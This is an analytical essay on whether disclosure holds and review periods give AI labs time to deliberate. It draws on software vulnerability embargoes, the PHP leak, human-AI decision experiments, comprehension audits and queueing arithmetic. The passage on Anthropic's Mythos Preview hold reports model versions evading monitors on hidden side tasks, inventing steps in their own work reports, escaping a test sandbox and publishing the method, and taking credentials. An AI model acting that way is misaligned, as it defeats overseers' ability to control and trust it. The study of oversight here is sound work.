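The legal presumptions that protect civilians don't cover training methods, so a laboratory has to choose its own default. For most results, it should presume against use until somebody approves them, because it can end an unnecessary hold the next morning but may never be able to correct a wrongly trained model. Warnings should be treated differently. If a researcher finds that a model already in use conceals what it is doing, the laboratory should release the finding when the waiting period ends, even without approval, because withholding it longer would not protect the people the model puts at risk.

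### Ninety days for software flaws

Computer security has long had holds on research findings. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw in a widely used program tells its maker privately and keeps the details secret for a set period, often 90 days, so that the maker can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. This practice is good evidence that a competitive industry can tolerate waiting periods, although the time is used for the repair and not for deciding whether to publish.

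Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, has some of the plainest rules. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team:

- publishes the details 90 days after telling the maker, whether or not a repair exists;
- publishes after 7 days if it finds attackers using the flaw against real users;
- publishes at once if somebody else has made the details public;
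- publishes earlier if the maker asks;
- may delay if publishing would probably cause harm on a huge scale that waiting would help prevent, which it has done five times in 12 years.

This hold ends in publication on day 90 by default. That makes sense because a default puts useful pressure on people only if it works against the side that gains from inaction, which here is the software's maker. The maker controls the repair and has reasons to delay it, since repairs cost money and a secret flaw causes no embarrassment. In an AI laboratory the incentives are reversed, because the team with a new result usually wants to use it. Release on expiry would reward that team whenever the reviewers did nothing.

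AI has made a 90-day wait before disclosing software flaws look too long. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, says language models have made it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw. The team used to give software makers up to 30 more days so that users could install a fix before the details were published. It stopped because attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and can't keep negotiating with makers over individual cases.

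Project Zero plans to cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. The reason is again that other people are more likely to find the same flaws, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). By the formula above, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 keeps the risk constant if rediscovery has become three times as fast.

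A laboratory should hold its most consequential training methods the longest, even though Anthropic holds the most dangerous software flaws for the shortest time. People already use the flawed software, so they are exposed on every day of the hold, whereas a training method can't hurt anybody until its hold ends.

### The PHP leak

The hardest recent test of a disclosure hold came in October 2026 and concerned PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed in 2024 that PHP could corrupt its own memory if it ran out of space at the wrong moment. Nobody had a concrete way to exploit the flaw. The security team drew up several repairs, but these risked breaking existing software, letting attackers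 crash servers, or forcing changes to many add-ons. The team worked by consensus, feared making the wrong choice, and stopped and restarted work for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

The developers had plenty of time in 2024 but no outside deadline. A hold that stays in place until someone lifts it could have the same problem. A laboratory that chooses this default therefore also needs a deadline for somebody to say yes or no, and a way to settle disagreements.

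On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack based on the same fault, and OpenAI independently reported the fault on the same day. The timing is notable evidence of rediscovery because the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. It is a little less surprising given that Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so both were searching the same code at the same time.

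This time the team made the fix its top priority, but couldn't publish it right away. PHP's developers release source code, and most people get PHP from other distributors, such as the makers of Linux systems. In an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Dusch, of the PHP Foundation, explained that all of these distributors needed time to prepare, as did firewall companies that could protect sites whose owners were slow to update. Close to 100 vendors were working towards a single release date, 22 October.

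The flaws stayed secret until the afternoon of 20 October, when a user of the forum Hacker News posted their official identifiers and a claim that they allowed attackers to take over servers (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The user later said that they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The post contained no technical details, but the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. A few hours later Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread before the firm could delete it. Constantin (2026) gives the sequence of events in *A structural failure*.

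Chainguard, one of the vendors and a distributor of secured software, then published repaired versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the official release at 14:00. Anyone could now compare the repaired software with the old version and look for the flaw. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises the defence of Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, who said that other security companies had confirmed attacks in progress and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those companies had seen only unsuccessful probing, and that Chainguard had acted without contacting the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group at once.

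Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that embargoes cannot exist if probing can end them, "because someone is always probing". He is right about the rule, but the danger Lorenc described was real. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. This was three days before the forum post, so the attempt did not depend on the leak. The PHP team had reserved the right to release early on "evidence of active exploitation", but the vendors evidently had no shared understanding of what counted as evidence or who would judge it. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage disclosure plan based on the case, under which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

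The most worrying detail in Lorenc's account, for anyone who relies on secrecy, is how small a hint Chainguard needed to find the flaw. On 16 October one of the original researchers told the company only that something was coming in PHP. That night it found the flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. Project Zero routinely publishes about as big a hint when it names the maker, the product and the date soon after reporting a flaw. AI laboratories could discover each other's held results in the same way. A public register of those results would help outsiders check that a company was respecting its holds, but it would also show rivals where to look.

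Even so, the hold mostly worked. It lasted 70 of the planned 72 days. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a large scale soon after the patches appeared. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). But by the end of the month, the feared wave of website hacks had been "largely averted" (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). By December people were asking whether the response had been an overreaction, a question that *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) addresses.

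A strict 30-day limit would have expired on 10 September, nearly six weeks before the repair was ready. Even ten weeks weren't quite enough, because the developers had to correct an incomplete repair in November (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). AI has shortened the time that a secret lasts much more than the time people need to deal with it. Project Zero could have made an exception for a case like this, but it would have to make exceptions often if such cases became common.

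The case damages premise 3 more than the others, although an AI laboratory starts from a better position than PHP did. A disclosure hold depends on agreement among people who don't work for each other. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that the private reporting form on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, has no field for the disclosure date, so the reporter and the maintainers have to agree on one. A laboratory that holds a training method can lock the file and keep the method out of its own training runs without needing 100 vendors to agree.

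### Proofs that a computer can check

When Calif demonstrated its attack to the PHP team, everyone quickly agreed that the flaw was real. The team's general rule, described in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), is that a member must read a report and try to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. This may not take long for a working attack. Deciding how to repair PHP without breaking other people's software took the rest of the ten weeks.

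Mathematics offers a more extreme example of fast checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its mathematical library. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need 197 days to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

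They could do this in a day because Lean leaves people so little to read. They have to check that the statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no illegitimate assumptions, and the computer checks the rest. A hold of several months would have added almost nothing to anyone's confidence in the proof.

Lean can't show what people will do with a theorem. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians had long been working out what would follow if it were true. But suppose an AI system found a fast way to find the prime factors of very large numbers, together with a Lean proof that the method works. Much of the encryption that protects banks and private messages depends on nobody having such a method, and replacing it would take years. Lean could also certify this proof in a day, but the discoverers would still need a long time to decide whom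 to tell.

Results in AI research seldom come with a proof, but many can be partly checked. Engineers can rerun an experiment to confirm that a new training method raises a model's test scores. They can't learn from the rerun whether the method also makes the model harder to supervise, or whether the company should want a model that is better at the tested task. A laboratory could therefore end the hold for correctness as soon as the checks pass, and set a separate, longer hold for deciding whether to use the result.

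## Whether waiting leads to deliberation

Premise 4 is that reviewers will spend a hold deliberating. Sharkey's doubts draw on Cummings's missile experiment, which concerned what people had to do in the interface and doesn't show whether more time would have helped them. Other researchers have since varied the time itself, but only on a scale of seconds, whereas a laboratory might impose a hold of days or weeks.

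### Waiting before the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested an enforced wait as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", devices borrowed from medicine that interrupt a quick judgement so that a person has to think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. They analysed answers from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI offered advice, and it was designed to misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

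Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with its confidence level. In the forcing designs, participants saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, made their own choice first and could then revise it, or had to click a button to see the suggestion.

| Adjusted averages | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
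|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs were more likely to find the right ingredient than people shown the advice at once, a medium-sized effect of 0.66 standard deviations. They were also less likely to follow the AI's wrong choice, though this effect was smaller, at 0.36 standard deviations. Wrong advice shown at once reduced accuracy, and the forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI.

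The forcing designs made no difference to performance across all the questions. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that on questions where the AI was right, success fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. That drop could be chance, but it is consistent with the idea that thinking harder also leads people to reject some good advice. In that case, a hold would not only delay a laboratory's work but also lead reviewers to reject some good results.

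These figures combine all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but this doesn't show that the wait works by itself, since a sample of this size could have missed a real difference. They expected the wait to help because people would form their own guess while they waited and then check the AI's explanation against it. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had already delayed an algorithm's answer and reported the benefit described in their title, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. They argue that a fast response suits a word processor, but perhaps not an algorithm that helps somebody decide on a prisoner's parole.

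In both studies, people waited before they saw the machine's answer, whereas a hold on research results usually starts when the reviewer opens a file that already contains the AI's conclusion. A laboratory could copy what probably helped in the experiments by showing reviewers the design and raw data first, having them write down what they think the data mean, and only then revealing the AI's interpretation. This adds hours at most, so it could also improve the review of results too urgent to wait a week.

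Delay can also change how much people trust an answer without making them examine it. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust*, found that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they arrive slowly. They explain that people think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't see effort as a sign of quality. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports on a study that suggests the opposite, and warns that people who equate slowness with quality may trust a slow system too much. Too much trust seems the greater danger for a laboratory, because staff could come to treat "it went through the two-week hold" as a mark of quality even if nobody had opened the file.

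Staff may also resist the kinds of review that work. When the AI was wrong, Buçinca's participants did best in the designs they liked and trusted least and found hardest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse. Researchers asked to choose between a silent one-week wait and a written prediction for every result would probably choose the wait.

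### More time after the answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied a situation closer to a reviewer's, because their participants saw the AI's prediction from the start. The 47 participants used ten facts about a student, such as past failures and absences, to predict whether the student would pass a course. They practised on 15 cases and were told that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. It was right in only 58 per cent of the 36 test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed its prediction in eight cases where a trained participant had good reason to disagree. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early.

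In the eight reversed cases, people disagreed with the AI 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The researchers estimated that each extra second added one percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Over 15 seconds, that is an increase of between 1.5 and 27 points, so it is fairly certain that disagreement rose with time, but not by how much. In the other cases, people disagreed about one time in ten however long they had, so the extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree in general.

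This is the best experimental support for premise 4, but the range of times tested limits it. A pilot had suggested that people needed at least about 10 seconds for the task and that 25 seconds was enough. The experiment therefore compares people who had to hurry with people who had enough time. It provides little evidence about people who have far more time than they need, such as a reviewer who could check a result in a day and has a week. When asked how often they had used all the time available, 15 of the 47 participants answered "frequently", 24 "occasionally" and 8 "rarely" or "never".

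Rastogi and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed amount of time among many decisions. Their answer was to give doubtful cases more and the rest a minimum. If a share p of cases is doubtful, the times have to satisfy

p·t_max + (1 − p)·t_min = the average time available per case.

Suppose a laboratory has an average of ten hours to review each result, a fifth of its results are doubtful, and every result must get at least five hours. It can then spend 30 hours on each doubtful result and five on each of the others. The researchers proved that this policy is best if extra time improves decisions where the AI is unsure but not where it is confident. In a second experiment, overall performance was roughly the same under every policy they tried, but people who were told how confident the AI was got better at rejecting wrong predictions it had made with low confidence.

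The policy has an obvious weakness for AI research, because the machine's confidence determines how closely people check its results. A system that is confidently wrong, or that conceals a fault, gets the least scrutiny. Rastogi and colleagues recommend a minimum above zero partly because an AI's confidence may be badly calibrated. A laboratory could also let people choose some results for long review, or pick them at random.

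### From seconds to weeks

In both experiments, participants had little to do during the wait except think about the question. A reviewer with a week has meetings, other results and projects of their own, and may not open the file until the last afternoon. So the experiments probably overstate how much of a long hold people would spend thinking. The AI was also wrong in at least a quarter of cases, which gave people regular reasons to doubt it. A reviewer whose last 200 approvals were all correct has much less reason to examine the next one closely.

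In some ways, waiting is more likely to help in a laboratory. Nobody could find new evidence about a meal by looking at its picture for longer, but a reviewer can rerun an experiment, ask a colleague, or request a test that the AI system didn't think of. Sharkey's account of deliberation requires this kind of search for missing evidence. Researchers may also be the kind of people who benefit most. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants by how much they enjoy hard thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 per cent. In the other half, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant. Expertise itself offers limited protection, since Buçinca and colleagues cite ample evidence that experts also fall back on shortcuts when making critical decisions.

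Reviewing an AI agent is also harder than any participant's task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, judging whether each step is safe and anticipating its consequences. They add that developers largely measure agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. Someone who supervises several agents all day is tired when they review a result, and a waiting period that only postpones the decision does not reduce that fatigue.

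The experiments therefore support setting a minimum time for review, because people who have less time defer to the AI too easily. They also support having people commit to a view before they see the AI's. They give no reason to expect that people will use a long waiting period to think, so a laboratory that wants deliberation has to assign it as work.

### Anthropic's 24-hour window

Anthropic did assign work when it held back an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later decided not to release generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the episode with unusual frankness, and it is the closest real case to the kind of hold this argument supports. Staff could start using new versions of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready, including in agentic tools such as Claude Code, where the model runs commands on the company's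 computers. Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that the company worried about a misaligned model acting against it from inside its systems.

For 24 hours, therefore, only a small testing group had access, and Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools for everybody else. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security meanwhile ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They:

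- ran a large automated audit of the model's behaviour, and repeated it with the model's internal awareness of being tested suppressed;
- tested how well it could evade safeguards, and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities;
- measured how much it could work out without writing down any reasoning;
- replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and monitored what the model did with them;
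- reviewed its recent behaviour in training;
- tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team put its findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The model needed someone's approval to go into use, even after the day had ended. This is level 3 on Sharkey's scale, with considerable work added to make the approval meaningful. The people who approved the model also run the research that a better model would speed up, which is a reason to want an outside check on such decisions.

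The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes misrepresented its own work by inventing steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. A day of waiting without investigation would have revealed none of this. Deliberation has to be able to end in a refusal, but because the recommendation was favourable, we can't tell from this episode whether a bad finding would have kept the model locked.

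Early versions went into wider internal use on 24 February. Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving those versions. One version was asked to try to break out of a sealed-off test computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Some versions took passwords and other credentials from the memory of running programs. One obtained the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate.

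Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, and that testing during the window had missed the most concerning behaviour. It gives several reasons. The automated auditor can't convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour is so rare that testers need very many transcripts to see it. Limiting access to a few people also limited the variety of situations in which the model was used. The 24-hour limit also "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures".

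More time would have helped with the last of these. Anthropic says the full assessment of the model took weeks and many hundreds of hours of expert time, while twenty people working without sleep could supply only 480 hours in a day. More time would help less with rarity. Anthropic observed attempts to cover up rule violations in fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions in internal testing. Even at one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 ordinary interactions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one case. Tests that provoke the behaviour can improve these odds, but only if they resemble the long sessions in which it occurs.

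The limited variety of situations is a deeper problem because the hold itself causes it. Reviewers can learn most of what they need to know about a proof by reading it, and much of what they need to know about a training method from small trial runs. But a model that works for hours on networked computers shows some of its faults only when many people use it for many purposes, which a hold prevents. A month of testing under the same restrictions might have found little more than the day did. Widening access in stages, with close monitoring and a fresh decision at each stage, would make more sense for such a model. The laboratory would accept some small incidents in order to learn about possible large ones while it can still withdraw the model.

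Anthropic found the exercise worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier version, so that technical faults would not use up the hold, and to run more of the tests inside the real agentic tools. Both changes are meant to improve the work done during the hold and don't require a longer one.

### A threshold of understanding

If time is a poor guide to how much thinking has happened, a laboratory could test whether people understand the result. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, supply a standard for this, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding of a task that a person must retain, in a given role and with AI assistance, to oversee the work meaningfully. It consists of three abilities:

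- verification, which means finding unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent language;
- reconstruction, which means rebuilding the reasoning, with its assumptions and trade-offs, without an automated summary and under time pressure;
- boundary awareness, which means noticing that evidence is missing or the risk too high, and stopping the process.

Strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A reviewer who spots every contradiction but never stops anything is below the threshold.

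Lin and colleagues argue that people lose these abilities when AI supplies finished work. Because they no longer build the solution themselves, they stop forming a detailed picture of how its parts fit together. They also start to accept answers that sound right without requiring them to pass a test. Nobody notices the loss day to day, because the output is usually good, until something goes wrong and somebody has to work out which assumption failed. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse quite suddenly at that point, while the person responsible is still approving everything as before.

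Losing the ability to check the work differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when they make a decision. A sceptical reviewer may be losing that ability, and a deferential one may still be able to rebuild the whole argument if pressed. The difference matters for a hold because if a reviewer can no longer follow the work, the error reduction r(t) stays near zero however long the hold lasts.

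Some experimental evidence suggests that AI assistance weakens understanding. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. But these developers were learning something new, and an expert with twenty years' experience may lose understanding much more slowly. Lin and colleagues don't measure where the threshold lies or show experimentally that the collapse is sudden, and they leave it to future studies to find out which abilities decline under which kinds of automation.

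To apply the standard, an organisation has to write down what the responsible people must still understand, test them without AI assistance, and say in advance what counts as failure. For software, Lin and colleagues suggest planting a bug for people to diagnose, or having them explain the reasons for a design before they extend it. If people fail, the organisation can redesign the tool, narrow the person's role, or move the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

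These checks can become a formality as easily as a hold can. People give stock answers to stock prompts, avoid a system that interrupts them too often, and skip verification when their employer rewards output. Lin and colleagues regard this as a rational response to incentives rather than a personal failing. They recommend using prompts selectively, for new, uncertain or high-stakes work, and giving people credit for the time they spend checking.

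The most serious objection is that better AI will make human understanding unnecessary. Lin and colleagues reply that fewer failures give people fewer chances to practise, so they will be least prepared for the rare failure that matters. Their argument gives a good reason to expect skills to decay, but it doesn't show that a well-practised person would catch what a very reliable system misses. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how bad the rare failures are, and in AI research they could include training a model that deceives its makers.

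### Comprehension audits

Lin and colleagues describe a standard but not a procedure that can stop work. Bodkin and colleagues provide such a procedure in their independent "comprehension audits". They compare the meeting between auditors and researchers to a thesis defence. It lasts about 90 minutes and is called at short notice, so that researchers can't learn the material just for the audit. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors may ask follow-up questions wherever an answer seems superficial.

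No single person has to know everything, but somebody on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. How much they need to know depends on the subject.

| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the process followed |
| Good familiarity | Key findings; analysis of the results |
| No explanation of root causes expected | The inside of the model; why it behaves as it does |

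A team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. If it fails, work stops until the auditors confirm that it has filled the gap. Work also stops if the meeting isn't held on time, and resumes only once it has been held. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals should face no penalty, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

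The prospect of an audit can also affect work that the auditors never select. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and others (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

Two invented cases, drafted by an AI model and edited by the authors, show where the line falls. In one, a team has built a program that tries many training configurations and automatically passes on the best model. Agents wrote about 70 per cent of the code, and a person reviewed every change in the normal time. The team leader explains the design well. When asked what happens to a run that stops early, he says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the program instead replaces missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a failed run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened,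 and the team fails. The review records had all looked healthy, and the records of a hold would have looked healthy too.

In the other case, an engineer saw a benchmark score swing by six points between two runs and can name three possible causes, but doesn't know which is right. Finding out would have taken two days, and the company needed the report that week, so the engineer repeated the run, got a normal score and reported that score. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first run and never entered the problem in the bug tracker. The team passes, with recommendations, because an error of scientific judgement is not a failure of comprehension if people understand the error when questioned.

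The second verdict fits what the audit is meant to measure, but it doesn't account for what the time condition is meant to protect. The engineer understood the work and knew what evidence was missing, but a deadline prevented the search for it. Deliberation requires understanding, since nobody can weigh alternatives to something they can't follow. But understanding isn't enough, because a team can fully understand a decision and still have made it in a hurry.

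A team could also pass the audits without knowing whether its new training method will make models harder to control, which is often the most important thing to know about such a method. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can, and a test that everyone fails would be useless. A team could therefore pass by explaining its code, data and results well enough.

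Sampling limits what the audits can catch. If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure; if one in twenty would fail, 90 audits are needed. This assumes that the failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If they recognised only half, 35 audits would be needed instead of 17. The method's main purpose is to detect that a company is widely losing control of its research, and it does this well, but it is poor at stopping one particular bad result, which may already be in use before any auditor sees it.

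No frontier laboratory has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature and propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, without binding consequences. They acknowledge that if the pilot finds no gaps, nobody will know whether the staff understand their work or the auditors failed to detect what they don't understand. Few organisations have the expertise to conduct the audits, and most of those depend on laboratories for access, which makes it awkward to fail a laboratory.

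A laboratory could combine the two ideas by putting the examination at the end of a hold and keeping the result locked until the reviewers pass. Last-minute study would then be welcome, since the hold is meant to give reviewers time to learn how the result works. The examiners could also ask how the reviewers looked for missing evidence, which alternatives they considered and what finding would have led them to refuse. The engineer in the second case would have had to spend the two days studying the result. The pilot's budget works out to about 45 hours of auditors' time per audit, including monitoring and preparation, so a laboratory could do this only for its most consequential results.

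## How the volume of results uses up deliberation time

An automated laboratory may produce far more results than its people could examine for 45 hours each. "More time to deliberate" can mean more waiting time (the days between a result's arrival and its use) or more attention (the hours a competent person spends working on it). A fixed hold doesn't solve the problem because it adds only waiting time. Reviewers have the same number of hours in a week whether each result waits for a day or a month.

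### Three hours or nine minutes

Suppose a laboratory has ten reviewers, each with 30 hours a week to examine results. Its review capacity, meaning the time competent people have to check results, is 300 hours a week. The reviewers can spend three hours on each result if 100 arrive each week, but only nine minutes if 2,000 do.

The length of the hold determines how many results are waiting at any moment. Little's law, a basic theorem about queues that John Little proved in 1961, states that on average

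items waiting = arrival rate × waiting time.

| Results arriving each week | Waiting under a one-week hold | Waiting under a four-week hold | Attention available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 3 hours |
| 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 36 minutes |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 9 minutes |

Extending the hold from one week to four makes the pile four times as large and leaves the last column as it was.

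A longer hold helps when results arrive unevenly. If 200 arrive one week and none the next, reviewers with a one-week hold have an hour and a half for each result, while those with a two-week hold have three hours. The longer hold spreads reviewers' attention more evenly over time, but it can't raise the average reviewer time available per result.

Thirty hours a week is also a generous assumption. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing other people's code. Ten such people would supply 60 to 100 hours, or two to three minutes for each of 2,000 results. Reviewers at that pace would be working much like the officers who described the Lavender list, however long the results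 had been waiting.

### When reviewers fall behind

In the earlier example, a laboratory produces 100 results a week and its reviewers get through 40. If results stay locked until somebody approves them, 3,120 will be waiting after a year, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 78 weeks, even if the official hold is one week. The backlog will keep growing as long as results arrive faster than reviewers can get through them.

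If results go into use when the hold expires, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, there are never more than about 100 waiting, so a manager can't tell from a short queue whether the reviewers are keeping up.

Queues can become long even when reviewers do keep up on average. In the simplest model, in which results arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time from arrival to decision is

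1 / (review capacity − arrival rate).

If reviewers can handle 100 results a week and 80 arrive, they finish reviewing a result, on average, a twentieth of a week after it arrives. With 95 arriving, this takes a fifth of a week, and with 99 it takes a whole week. A manager who gives reviewers more work because they are idle a fifth of the time removes the spare capacity that kept the queue short.

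### Holds along a chain

Research often proceeds in chains, where each step needs the result of the one before. The number of steps in such a chain is its serial depth. If there are n steps of w days each, and the laboratory holds every result for h days, the chain takes

n(w + h) days.

A seven-day hold after each step lengthened a research project by about a quarter when people needed a month for each step, but it makes the project eight times as long when agents need a day. For example, a project of 20 one-day steps takes 20 days without holds and 160 days with them.

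The laboratory could instead hold results only after every fifth step. The chain then takes 20 + 4 × 7 = 48 days. In exchange, agents build on results that nobody has reviewed, and if reviewers find a fault they may have to order up to five steps redone. Suppose that each step has a probability q of being faulty, that reviewers always catch the fault at the next hold, and that the laboratory then repeats the whole block of k steps and its hold. The chain takes on average

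(n/k) × (kw + h) / (1 − q)^k days.

The table gives the result if one step in 20 is faulty.

| Hold after | Days if nothing goes wrong | Average days with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 160 | 168 |
| Every fifth step | 48 | 62 |
| Every tenth step | 34 | 57 |
| The last step only | 27 | 75 |

Ten steps is the fastest of these intervals, and waiting until the end is slower because the laboratory often has to start again. But the formula counts only days. Repeating an experiment takes time and computing, but if a step gave an agent permissions that it then misused, repeating the step doesn't undo the harm. The holds should come before steps like that, wherever they fall in the chain. Spacing out the holds doesn't reduce the reading either, since each one now covers five results instead of one.

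A laboratory can keep its machines busy during the holds by running several independent chains of steps. If each step takes one day of work and a seven-day hold, the laboratory can run eight chains and start a step in a different one each day. It still completes one step a day, so its total output hardly falls. But in 160 days it finishes eight chains of 20 steps, whereas without holds it could have completed a single chain of 160 steps.

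Which of the two is better depends on where progress comes from. A laboratory with many unrelated questions loses little by working on them side by side, but one that mainly builds each improvement on the last, as when each model helps to develop the next, loses a great deal. People who want holds because they fear runaway progress may see this as an advantage, since holds slow the kind of work that compounds.

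Running many lines of work at once also leaves more of them unfinished, as software companies are discovering. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an article in the newsletter of the software-testing company CircleCI, draws on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Since the first quarter, activity on branches, the separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes, had risen by 40 per cent on a typical day, but most teams were not delivering faster. CircleCI sells tools for this problem, but Little's law predicts this pattern if work starts faster than people can finish it.

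### Longer waits at 655 firms

The best evidence on whether review holds back AI-assisted work comes from ordinary software companies. What they review is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally has to approve. Most pull requests are smaller than a research result, but a lot of AI research enters a laboratory's systems as pull requests.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools, using differences in when they adopted them. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the study's main findings on coding agents.

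| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Total labour spent on review | +43.4% |

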